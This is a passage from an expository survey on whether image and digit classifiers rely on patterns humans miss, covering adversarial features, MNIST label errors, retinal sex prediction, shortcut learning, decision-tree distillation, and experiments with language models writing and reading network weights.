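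Later researchers have questioned whether the hidden patterns should count as useful at all. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made one set of images that kept only the robust features of a trained network and another that kept only the non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set with labels and by three methods that use no labels: matching different versions of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing noise. They then divided each network's accuracy by what the same method achieved with natural photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 79% for the robust features and 31% for the non-robust ones. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts tied to one way of training.

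This is good evidence that such features are less general than ears or wheels, but it doesn't settle whether they are real. Li and colleagues assume that a useful feature should work under many training methods, but a subtle clue to an image's category might matter only to a network that has to name the category. They also extracted the features from networks trained with labels, which may favour training with labels over the other methods. The "robust" features hardly made networks robust under those other methods, so the division between robust and non-robust features is less clear than the original experiment suggested.

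*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile patterns are small fragments of meaningful ones. For example, part of the texture of fur could look like noise by itself but still belong to something people recognise. The paper separates these from fragile patterns that are artefacts of the dataset and are unrelated to anything robust. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also keeps Nakkiran's distinction, and uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

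None of these experiments can show whether a pattern is a fact about deer or only about CIFAR-10. The test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, so any accidental feature of the collection that correlates with a category will help on both. For example, a network that recognised deer by a quirk of how people had shrunk the photographs would pass the relabelling test. The experiments show that networks use patterns people do not see, but not that networks do better than people. In the strict version, the networks that could learn only from those patterns got more than half of CIFAR-10 wrong.

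### How much better than people a digit network could be

For recognising MNIST digits, the patterns the textbook's network uses are worse than the ones people use. The network misreads 458 of the 10,000 test images. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, puts the human error rate at about 0.2%, or 20 images, but notes that nobody had measured it on the whole test set.

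The best networks are much closer. *MNIST-NET10* (2020) lists earlier combinations of classifiers that misread between 13 and 21 test images. In *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (2020), An, Lee and colleagues had several groups of convolutional networks vote and reached up to 99.91% accuracy, or nine errors. If the human figure is accurate, that is fewer than half as many mistakes as people make.

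That comparison is based on 11 images and an estimate of human error from part of the data. Nine errors is also a best result, and Keysers warns that trying many versions of a method on the same test images makes the estimated error rate too low. Yadav and Bottou's reconstruction of MNIST recovered 50,000 test digits that had never been distributed. On these, the error rates of known classifiers differed slightly from the published ones, but the ranking of the classifiers mostly held.

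A bigger difficulty is that some of the labels may be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a network's predictions to pick out the 100 most suspicious labels in the MNIST test set. They showed each image to five people online and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it, which happened for 15 images. Most of the five chose the network's digit for ten of these images, and neither the network's digit nor the label for three. There was no majority for the other two.

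A reader who rejects all 15 labels cannot score above 99.85%. A combination of networks with only nine errors must have given the recorded label for at least six of those 15 images, so it outscored such a reader partly by giving labels that most people rejected. It may have detected some sign of the digit the writer intended. It may also have learned the habits of whoever assigned the labels, or matched those labels by chance. On photographs, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduce systematic labelling errors more than smaller ones, and that they can score higher than smaller networks on the original labels but lower on the corrected ones.

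Keysers shows some of the hardest MNIST images and says that certain 3s and 5s, and certain 4s and 9s, are impossible to tell apart from the image alone. Suppose that 70% of the people who would draw exactly the same image meant a 4 and 30% meant a 9. The best possible rule is to classify it as a 4, which is wrong 30% of the time. No pattern in the image can improve on that, because the image doesn't show which digit the writer meant. Keysers mentions one test image labelled 9 that we might prefer a classifier to label 4.

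A digit's label records which digit the writer meant, and people write digits so that others can read them. If a writer meant a 9 but most readers see a 4, the digit is badly written, and usually nothing else in the image would show a network that it was a 9. A network can do better than readers only where the ink carries some sign of the writer's intention that readers overlook. Such signs may exist, for example in the way a pen stroke thickens as it changes direction. But if readers get 99.8% of the digits right, a network that used all these signs could improve on them by at most 0.2 percentage points.

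A network has more room to outperform people when people make more mistakes. In a 2013 competition on handwritten Chinese characters, the winning network had an error rate of 2.61%, according to *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (2014), compared with a reported 4.81% for people. The labels there also record what writers meant, so a network can do better than readers even with this kind of label. However, the network worked from a record of the pen's movement rather than a finished picture, and Chinese has thousands of characters, some rare and many similar. People may have made more mistakes because of haste or unfamiliarity, not because the network used patterns they couldn't see.

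### Reading a person's sex from the retina

A network has much more room to find patterns people miss when its labels don't depend on what people can see. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from more than 284,000 patients, with labels taken from the patients' records (*Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*). One label was the patient's sex, which eye doctors had not known how to tell from such photographs. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time.

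This is the best case for Weinberger's position, since the network found a real pattern that no expert had noticed, and people could not directly read the criteria it used. Poplin and colleagues made heatmaps, which highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but they could not say how those regions differed between men and women. In 2021 Edward Korot and colleagues found that a network was less accurate at the same task on eyes with disease in the fovea, the centre of sharpest vision, so that region seems to matter too.

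For *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained their own network to tell a patient's sex from photographs of the retina. They studied visualisations of what it used and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female eyes might differ. They then tested the guesses without the network, by measuring a separate set of photographs, and found a difference for nine. Five of those nine held up when tested again on new photographs. In men, the visible blood vessels had a greater total length, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men.

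The researchers then taught these differences to 26 eye doctors. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance at telling men's eyes from women's, and afterwards they did significantly better. People could therefore see and describe at least some of what the network had found. Nobody had looked for these differences before because doctors don't need a retinal photograph to know a patient's sex.

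The study confirms that the five differences exist in eyes, but it does not give the network's full criteria, because the network might depend on these differences only slightly or use others as well. It still shows how people can turn an unreadable pattern into a claim about the world and check it.

### Evidence for accidental cues

Other evidence suggests that much of what networks use is less impressive. 3Blue1Brown's network confidently classifies noise as a 5. According to Nautilus, Clune and his colleagues Anh Nguyen and Jason Yosinski produced patterns, meaningless to people, that a photograph classifier labelled as a starfish or a cheetah with at least 99.6% confidence. In the same study, they made static-like images that an MNIST network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

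Clune's patterns do not depend entirely on the oddities of one network. Dileep George, who co-founded an AI company, pointed a phone app at the "starfish" on a page, at an angle and under different lighting, and the app also called it a starfish. Both networks had apparently learned features of starfish photographs, such as wavy orange lines, and could respond to them without the rest of the animal. It is also unclear how much we can learn from a confident answer to noise. Budd's rule uses sensible criteria for 3s and 4s, but it would give an answer for any scribble. A network that has seen only digits and must choose one of the ten has no basis for treating noise differently.

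In *What made you do this?* (2019), Brandon Carter and colleagues avoid artificial patterns by using pixels from real images. They blank out one pixel at a time, always the one whose removal lowers the network's confidence least, until none are left. They then restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence passes a chosen level. The restored pixels are enough for a confident answer when all the others have a neutral value, which is a weaker condition than a sufficient reason must meet. On MNIST, small sets of pixels kept a network confident about a digit.

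Their later paper, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), applies a faster version of the method to colour photographs. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 remained confident with 95% of each image hidden, leaving about 51 of 1,024 pixels, from which people could not make out the object. On larger photographs, pixels near the border were often sufficient for a confident classification. New networks trained on these pixels alone reached high accuracy on test images reduced in the same way. Carter and colleagues conclude that the patterns are valid statistics of the dataset, but that networks relying on them may perform poorly outside it. However, the method selected the pixels using the original network and the whole image, so their positions may reveal part of that network's answer.

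Robert Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a pattern that works on one collection of images but fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a small network, also fully connected, that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images with the same arrangement well, but when the researchers moved the shapes, they found that its criterion was position and that it ignored shape.

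Digit networks show similar weaknesses. MNIST-C, which Norman Mu and Justin Gilmer published in 2019, changes the MNIST test images in 15 ways, such as blurring them, tilting them and adding lines. People can still read the digits, but the accuracy of networks trained on ordinary MNIST falls substantially. Hossein Hosseini and colleagues had found the same effect in 2017 when they swapped black and white. The half-pixel shift in MNIST and the mask that Pearce and colleagues built from edge pixels show that networks depend on how the digits are positioned in the image.

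Failing on altered digits shows that a network's criteria differ from a reader's, but those criteria aren't necessarily all accidental. A good rule about where dark strokes curve could still give the wrong answer when the strokes are white. The half-pixel shift is a better example of an accident, because it would disappear if someone prepared the same handwriting again without the rounding error.

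### Artefacts that are still useful

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that a choice between real patterns and mere noise leaves out artefacts, an important third case, which arise from the way an instrument or method processes its input. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), he takes the relabelling experiment seriously and suggests that some of the fragile patterns may be artefacts, while others may be real features of the world that only a different kind of perception could pick up.

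A lens flare is an artefact caused by reflections inside the camera. The streak of light was never in the scene, but it shows a viewer roughly where the sun was. Buckner's other example is the Gibbs phenomenon, the ripples that appear beside a sharp edge when someone rebuilds a signal from a limited number of smooth waves. The original signal had no ripples, but they reliably show that an edge is near. A network could use either artefact to make correct predictions, but a scientist who took the ripples for a property of the object would be wrong.

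Keysers quotes MNIST's creators, who explain that the original scans were purely black and white and that the program that resized them produced the grey pixels. The grey fringe around a stroke therefore depends partly on how much the program shrank or enlarged the digit. If people tend to write some digits smaller than others, the fringe could help to identify them. A network that used it would have a criterion that predicts the digit and reflects a fact about handwriting, but only through a side effect of the software.

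Buckner connects this with Nelson Goodman's riddle about induction. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and people examine it before a certain date, or if it is blue and they don't. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we cannot tell from past observations whether to predict that the next one will be green or grue. Likewise, we cannot tell from test images from the same collection whether a network has learned the shape of a 3 or some other property that has so far accompanied that shape. People prefer "green" because it fits the rest of what they know about emeralds, and a network trained only on labelled images has no such background. Buckner therefore wants researchers to develop a theory of the artefacts that deep learning produces. Engineers who understand lens flares can remove them or use them, and he thinks people could learn to do the same with these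 artefacts.

### Tests that would tell the explanations apart

Accuracy on MNIST's own test images doesn't show which explanation is right, because any accidental pattern in the collection helps on those images too. A better test would use digits from new writers, scanned with different equipment and prepared by a different program. A network that relies on real regularities in handwriting should keep most of its accuracy once the size and position of the new digits have been adjusted, while one that relies on side effects of MNIST's preparation should become less accurate, even though people read the new digits as well as the old ones.

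Researchers could repeat the relabelling experiment by altering and relabelling MNIST digits, training a new network on them, and testing it on the independent collection. If the new network read those digits well, the hidden patterns would have to be features of handwriting rather than of MNIST. Researchers could also check whether the patterns work under several training methods, as Li and colleagues did, but failing that check would be weaker evidence against a pattern than failing on new handwriting.

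To test whether a network picks up patterns that people miss, researchers need images that readers misread or disagree about, and a reliable record of the digit each writer meant. The writer would have to state the digit at the time, because looking at a disputed image again can't settle what it was. If people misread 0.2% of digits, researchers would need about 100,000 digits to find 200 misread ones. Suppose they find 200 images on which readers split evenly between two digits. Guessing between the two would get about 100 right, give or take 7, so a network that got 130 right would be using something in the ink that the readers had missed.

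Even then, someone would still have to carry out Delavari and colleagues' last steps, which are to guess what the pattern is, measure it in new handwriting without the network, and teach it to readers. If the readers then did better on disputed digits, the pattern would be one that people had missed but could learn. If many serious attempts failed while the network kept its advantage on new collections, that would be the first good evidence from digits for Weinberger's claim.

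## Whether the criteria can be written down as rules or weights

Researchers can test a written rule for reading digits as they test a network, by counting its right answers on the 10,000 MNIST test images. It is harder to decide what counts as a rule that a person can follow, because a rule may need a few words, ten pictures to compare an image with, or hundreds of pictures and a lot of arithmetic. A rule that reads digits well may not be the criterion a particular network uses, and it may not make the same mistakes as that network.

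### A decision tree that imitates a network

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) gave up on understanding a network through its hidden units. They point out that a network can rely on a very large number of weak regularities, and that nothing inside it separates those that hold for the data in general from accidents of the training sample. They instead trained a more readable model to imitate the network's outputs, a method called distillation.

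Their readable model is a kind of decision tree. Each step in an ordinary tree asks about a single input, such as whether one pixel is darker than mid-grey, and the last answer leads to a leaf, which holds the classification. In Frosst and Hinton's soft version, every question involves the whole image. Branching point i has a bias bᵢ and a picture of 784 weights, wᵢ, which they call a filter. An image x goes to the right with probability

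pᵢ(x) = σ(β(wᵢ·x + bᵢ))

and otherwise to the left. The larger β is, the more clear-cut the decisions are. Apart from β, this is the formula for a hidden unit in the textbook's network. But a hidden unit sends its value to all ten outputs, where it mixes with 29 others, while a branching point only chooses a direction.

Each leaf has a list of ten probabilities, one per digit, that is the same for every image. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. If an image goes right at the first branching point with probability 0.9 and right again with probability 0.7, it reaches that leaf with probability 0.63. The other leaf on the right gets 0.27, and the leaves on the left share the remaining 0.1. The program picks the leaf with the highest probability and returns the most probable digit on its list. Averaging over all the leaves would be slightly more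 accurate, but then every filter in the tree would contribute to every answer. Frosst and Hinton accepted the small loss of accuracy so that the filters along a single path would explain each answer.

A convolutional network trained on MNIST read 99.21% of the test digits correctly. A soft decision tree with eight decisions per image got at most 94.45% when trained on the labels alone, and 96.76% when trained on a mixture of the labels and the network's predictions.

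Trees trained directly on labels do worse partly because few images reach the branching points near the bottom. A tree that makes eight decisions per image has 256 leaves, so 60,000 training images leave an average of about 234 per leaf, and the filters just above the leaves can easily fit accidental patterns in them. The network's predictions contain more information than the labels. For example, an image may be labelled only as a 3, while the network gives 3 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.15. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) reports a similar benefit for ordinary decision trees. Its MNIST network was 99.25% accurate, and at every depth tested, a tree distilled from the network did better than one trained directly.

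Frosst and Hinton also show a smaller soft tree that makes four decisions per image. At one of its last branching points, only 3 and 8 are still likely answers. The filter there responds to ink in the two areas where it would join the ends of a 3 to make an 8. An image that reaches this point is therefore a 3 if both areas are empty, which anyone can check by eye.

This is close to the kind of criterion people have been looking for, but it applies only to images that three earlier filters have sent to that point. Those filters have to separate larger groups of digits, and the digits in a group may share no property that people have a name for. Sometimes a group does share such a property, as in a tree trained on positions from the board game Connect 4, where the first filter separated games with pieces near the edges from games with pieces in the centre.

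The tree that scored 96.76% is also more than eight times as large as the textbook's network, with 202,735 adjustable numbers in its 255 filters and 256 leaves. Explaining one answer takes only eight filters, but these contain 6,272 weights, so the explanation is short only if somebody can describe each filter in a phrase, as Frosst and Hinton did for the 3 and the 8.

The tree also doesn't fully describe the network it imitates. The network misread 79 test images and the tree misread 324, so they disagree on at least 245 images and possibly as many as 403. Frosst and Hinton say that the tree works "in a completely different way", and they recommend using it as the classifier when someone needs explanations. That may be good advice, but it replaces the network without explaining it.

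*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) suggests that looking inside the network could help. Finding a decision tree from data or from a network's answers alone is computationally hard. The paper gives an algorithm that finds one in polynomial time, which grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem, provided the network's hidden units already encode the tree's steps in a simple way. This would be useful if a digit network matched a small tree, but the paper doesn't show that one does.

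### Digit weights that a language model wrote

If people know what makes a 3, they could try to write that knowledge directly into a network's weights. According to *Reading Made-Up Minds*, a 2026 essay, an old objection to neural networks is that their weights are a mass of numbers with no visible meaning, which makes programming them by hand seem unthinkable. The essay mentions a version of this objection from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, in the 1988 edition of their book *Perceptrons*.

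On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reporting that a language model had written the weights of a network that plays the computer game Breakout. The model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, did this in a single reply, without running any code. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, describes three days spent repeating some of the experiments and adding new ones, including one on MNIST.

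Astra describes what the hidden units are for before it gives their weights. If a digit network written this way were as accurate as a trained one, its description would give working criteria in ordinary terms.

The network had to have 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and 10 outputs, for a total of 26,506 parameters. Astra wrote the weights without tools or access to the images. Its design was much the same in each of three runs. The first layer contained coarse detectors for ink in particular regions, strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and the second layer compared their results with several hand-drawn variants of each digit. This design is very similar to what 3Blue1Brown had hoped to find in a trained network.

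The three networks classified 55.7%, 47.2% and 46.0% of the test images correctly, an average of 49.6%. They recognised 74% to 86% of the 0s and 1s, but only 17% to 23% of the 9s, the textbook's example of a digit that seems easy to describe.

Astra might have recalled a digit network from its training data, so Goworek and colleagues also asked it to write networks for digits rotated by a quarter turn. These scored 44.4% to 57.5% on rotated digits, with an average of 49.4%, but only 18% to 22% on upright ones. A network written for upright digits scored 12% on rotated ones. Astra therefore seems to have worked out where the ink would fall for each orientation.

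Training a network of the same shape on the 60,000 training images gave an accuracy of 96.7%. A template classifier, which compares an image with the average image of each digit and picks the closest, scored 82.0%. The template classifier is itself a very simple network. With x for the image and m for the average image of one digit, the squared distance between them is

‖x − m‖² = ‖x‖² − 2m·x + ‖m‖²

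The first term is the same for all ten digits, so the closest average belongs to the digit with the highest value of

m·x − ½‖m‖²

That is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the weights are the pixel values of the average image. Anyone with the training images can therefore use averaging alone to write a network with no hidden units and 7,850 numbers that beats Astra's by more than 32 percentage points.

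The template classifier was built from the data and Astra's weights were not, so this comparison does not show that detectors for strokes and loops are a worse basis for reading digits than average images. Someone writing weights without seeing the images has to guess how far people slant their 9s and where a typical loop ends up after MNIST's scaling and centring. A fairer test would keep Astra's detectors but let a person or a program adjust their positions using the training images. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for ordinary Python code for the games, but they do not report asking for a digit classifier in that form. If such a classifier also scored about 50%, the obstacle would be Astra's limited information about handwriting. If it scored much higher, the obstacle would be translating that information into weights.

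For these reasons, the result adds little to the argument that no short description exists. One model's failure to write a good rule under one set of conditions, in three runs per version of the task, does not show that no good rule exists. Nielsen also said that simple ideas for reading digits easily reach a score at least as high. Another weakness of the note is that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote most of the code for the experiments, and nobody has independently reviewed it.

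The ability is also changing quickly. Among the models that Goworek and colleagues tested, the best one released in July 2026 wrote Breakout networks that scored about 31, while Astra's averaged 457. Current models may also be bad at judging their own failures. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks that involve reading, fixing and writing weights, and even the best could not tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

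### A written network turned back into code

Breakout was a much easier case. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play and break bricks, and these experiments used a version with a 10 × 10 grid of zeros and ones. Astra's three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, the first two close to the 517 that Takehi and colleagues reported. A network of the same shape trained by trial and error scored 25. Goworek and colleagues think this network was probably weak, since other researchers have reported 679 for a well-tuned one, though perhaps under different conditions.

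Of the 20,486 weights in the network from the MIT post, only 815 are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Many of the weights are very large, which makes the units act like switches. With the textbook's σ, for example, a sum of 0.05 gives σ = 0.51, which is neither on nor off. If every weight and the bias are 200 times larger, the sum is 10 and σ is 0.99995.

Goworek and colleagues then gave this network to Opus 5.5 and to Astra, separately, and asked each to translate it into Python. They gave the models the game's rules and let them do calculations on the weights, but told them not to run the network. Opus 5.5 finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested and matched its average score of 502.9 across 1,000 games.

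The two models also gave the same explanation of how the network works. According to both, two units register the ball's direction, four more compute which column it will come down in, and the second layer sends the paddle there. No connection leads from the bricks, so they don't affect the network's play. Programs translated from badly designed networks, which scored 14 and 1, also matched those networks in every state tested, including their mistakes.

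This is the most complete recovery of what a network does, but language models wrote all the networks that Goworek and colleagues translated. Each of those networks started as a plan with a few named steps, and the translation recovered that plan. A network trained on the game has no such plan. It uses nearly all of its weights, and their median size is 0.08, compared with 10 in Astra's network. The digit networks that Astra wrote could probably be translated back into code in the same way, but the program, though readable, would get half the digits wrong.

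Goworek and colleagues describe digit recognition as a task with no program to compile. That reasonably describes what Astra could do, but whether a short program exists is disputed. The template classifier is a program only a few lines long, if we allow it to use ten pictures.

### What each gain in accuracy costs

Here are the scores together, along with the darkness baseline from *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*:

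| Classifier | Test accuracy | What a person has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Average darkness | 22.25% | One measurement and ten reference values |
| Network written by Astra | 49.6% | Up to 64 units, designed to detect strokes, regions and loops or to match digit shapes |
| Template classifier | 82.0% | Ten average images |
| Soft tree trained on labels | 94.45% | Eight filters for each image, out of 255 |
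| Trained network with two layers of 32 units | 96.7% | 26,506 parameters without a description |
| Soft tree distilled from a network | 96.76% | Eight filters for each image, out of 255 |
| Convolutional network | 99.21% | Parameters without a description |

Astra's network uses dozens of measurements where the darkness classifier uses one, but a person can still say what they are for. The template classifier is more accurate still and has a shorter rule, which is to choose the digit whose average image is closest. However, the rule includes nothing about the parts of a digit, such as curves or gaps. An image counts as a 3 because its ink overlaps a blurred 3 more than it overlaps any of the other nine blurred digits.

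The soft tree gains another 12 percentage points by replacing the ten averages with 255 filters, which are harder to interpret than average images because they need not look like digits. Distillation then adds 2.3 points without making the tree harder to read, since its size and form stay the same. Bilinear networks lose less than 1% of their accuracy when cut down to ten eigenvectors per digit. They may do about as well as the tree with these hundred pictures, though all hundred count towards every answer.

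The distilled tree is as accurate as the trained network with two layers of 32 units, and more accurate than the textbook's network. So a classifier whose answers people can follow one at a time can read digits at least as well as a small network that nobody can follow. But the tree makes about four times as many mistakes as the network it imitates.

All these scores measure what a computer gets when it carries out each rule exactly, not how well people do using the rules. Testing people would be awkward, because someone who compares a 3 with ten average images will recognise the 3 and ignore the comparison. Researchers could avoid this problem by having one person report only whether there is ink in the areas a rule mentions, and another, who cannot see the image, work out the answer. Neither Frosst and Hinton nor Goworek and colleagues tried anything like this.

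### Reading the weights of trained networks

Takehi and colleagues also claimed that Astra could read learned weights. They gave it the weights of small game-playing networks as plain text, and it named the games. Goworek and colleagues repeated this with four networks, three times each. Astra and Opus 5.5 both named the right game every time, but their accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled.

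Several people objected to the claim within days. According to Goworek and colleagues, Matthew Honnibal pointed out that only three of the experiments used raw weights alone, and that in others the model could run Python. Neel Nanda thought the post was best read as showing that Astra is surprisingly good at old-fashioned mechanistic interpretability. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that the ability probably came from training on people's earlier experiments.

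Another critic, Sean Goedecke, showed that a person can read much of the same information from a heatmap of the first layer. Each input to a game network stands for a known kind of object on a known square of the grid. Inputs that are never active in training keep their small starting weights, like the corner pixels in MNIST, so the larger weights show where each kind of object appeared. In the heatmap for Breakout, the paddle's row is easy to see.

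To find out whether Astra could read more than this, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra named the game in all three runs and found the nine holes. When it read a network from a shorter training run that used only six of the holes, it found those six. But it wrongly inferred that the player collected a mole by stepping on it, and it mistook the hitting action for one the player should avoid. In another game, the player could fire at targets above and below, which Astra identified in only one of three runs.

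The same kind of map would be even less useful for digits. For the textbook's network, it would show that ink often falls in the middle of the image and rarely at the edges. All ten digits use the middle, so the map would not show what separates a 3 from an 8.

Smaller models interpret networks less reliably. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, could interpret one of the post's networks while running on his laptop. In the Turing Institute's tests, the same model named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 when the weights were shuffled.

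### Japanese characters, frogs and vehicles

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested Opus 5.5 on small convolutional image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. He trained them on five image datasets and gave the model every weight as text. The model had no tools, could not run the networks, and was not given the names of the datasets or their classes.

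Opus 5.5 was good at local arithmetic. These networks keep a running average of how much each channel's values vary, which starts at 1. Each training step multiplies the old average by 0.9 and adds 10% of a new measurement. If the new measurements are small, the average after three steps will be close to 0.9³ = 0.729. Opus 5.5 found values near this in networks that Ahmed had stopped training after three steps, and it correctly inferred that they had trained for about three.

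The model also made impressive calculations about a network trained on handwritten Japanese characters. The prompt described the images as colour, with red, green and blue inputs, but the characters are grey, so all three inputs always have the same value. Training therefore changes their weights by the same amount, and any difference between them is left over from the random start. Each filter has 27 inputs, and by default such weights start between −1/√27 and 1/√27, so two of them can differ by at most 2/√27, or about 0.385. In the two networks that Ahmed tested first, the largest differences were 0.367 and 0.345, so the model correctly ruled out colour images, although networks trained on colour photographs of fast food also stayed just below the limit.

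From other statistics, the model inferred that the images had dark backgrounds and sparse strokes, and it then named MNIST with 80% and 85% confidence. When Ahmed asked it to describe each class in one of these networks, it described them as digits and got all ten wrong. The mistake was partly due to how he had prepared the images, which moved the background value closer to MNIST's. Still, although the network classified 97.84% of its characters correctly, the model's account would not have let a person tell one character from another.

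A test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, separated what Opus 5.5 calculated from what it remembered. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Given an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Opus 5.5 identified the dataset and, when asked, named all ten classes. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network worked as before, and Opus 5.5 still noticed that these four outputs formed a group. But it concluded that the classes were in the standard order, and it interpreted nine pairs of classes, all wrongly. For example, it took automobiles and trucks for deer and horses.

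The language model described a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs. It correctly found that a feature it called dark green favours one output, but it labelled that output "frog" when the output stood for trees. Rudin's warning about labelling a unit as a face detector applies here too, because a language model can find a real pattern in the weights and then give it a familiar but wrong name.

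Ahmed concludes that the model combines local arithmetic with assumptions about well-known image collections. According to its output, the model read the first and last layers closely and only sampled those in between. For a digit network, that would leave out most of what we want to know. We already know that the fourth output stands for 3, but a criterion has to connect the ink to that output through all the layers between them.

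These results come mostly from single runs of one model, and Ahmed used Claude Code, another Anthropic product, to assign the scores. He also did not ask the model to calculate a network's output for a particular image, which would have tested more directly whether it could follow the middle layers. Following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) mentions a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra, also without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. The textbook's digit network has nearly seven times as many parameters as those larger networks.

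A calculator would remove this obstacle. Ahmed proposes giving the model Python and seeing whether it then recognises the satellite images. For digits, researchers could give the model a trained network, let it run the network on the MNIST images, and ask it for a rule that people can apply. They could then check the rule against the network's answers on new images, including those it misreads.
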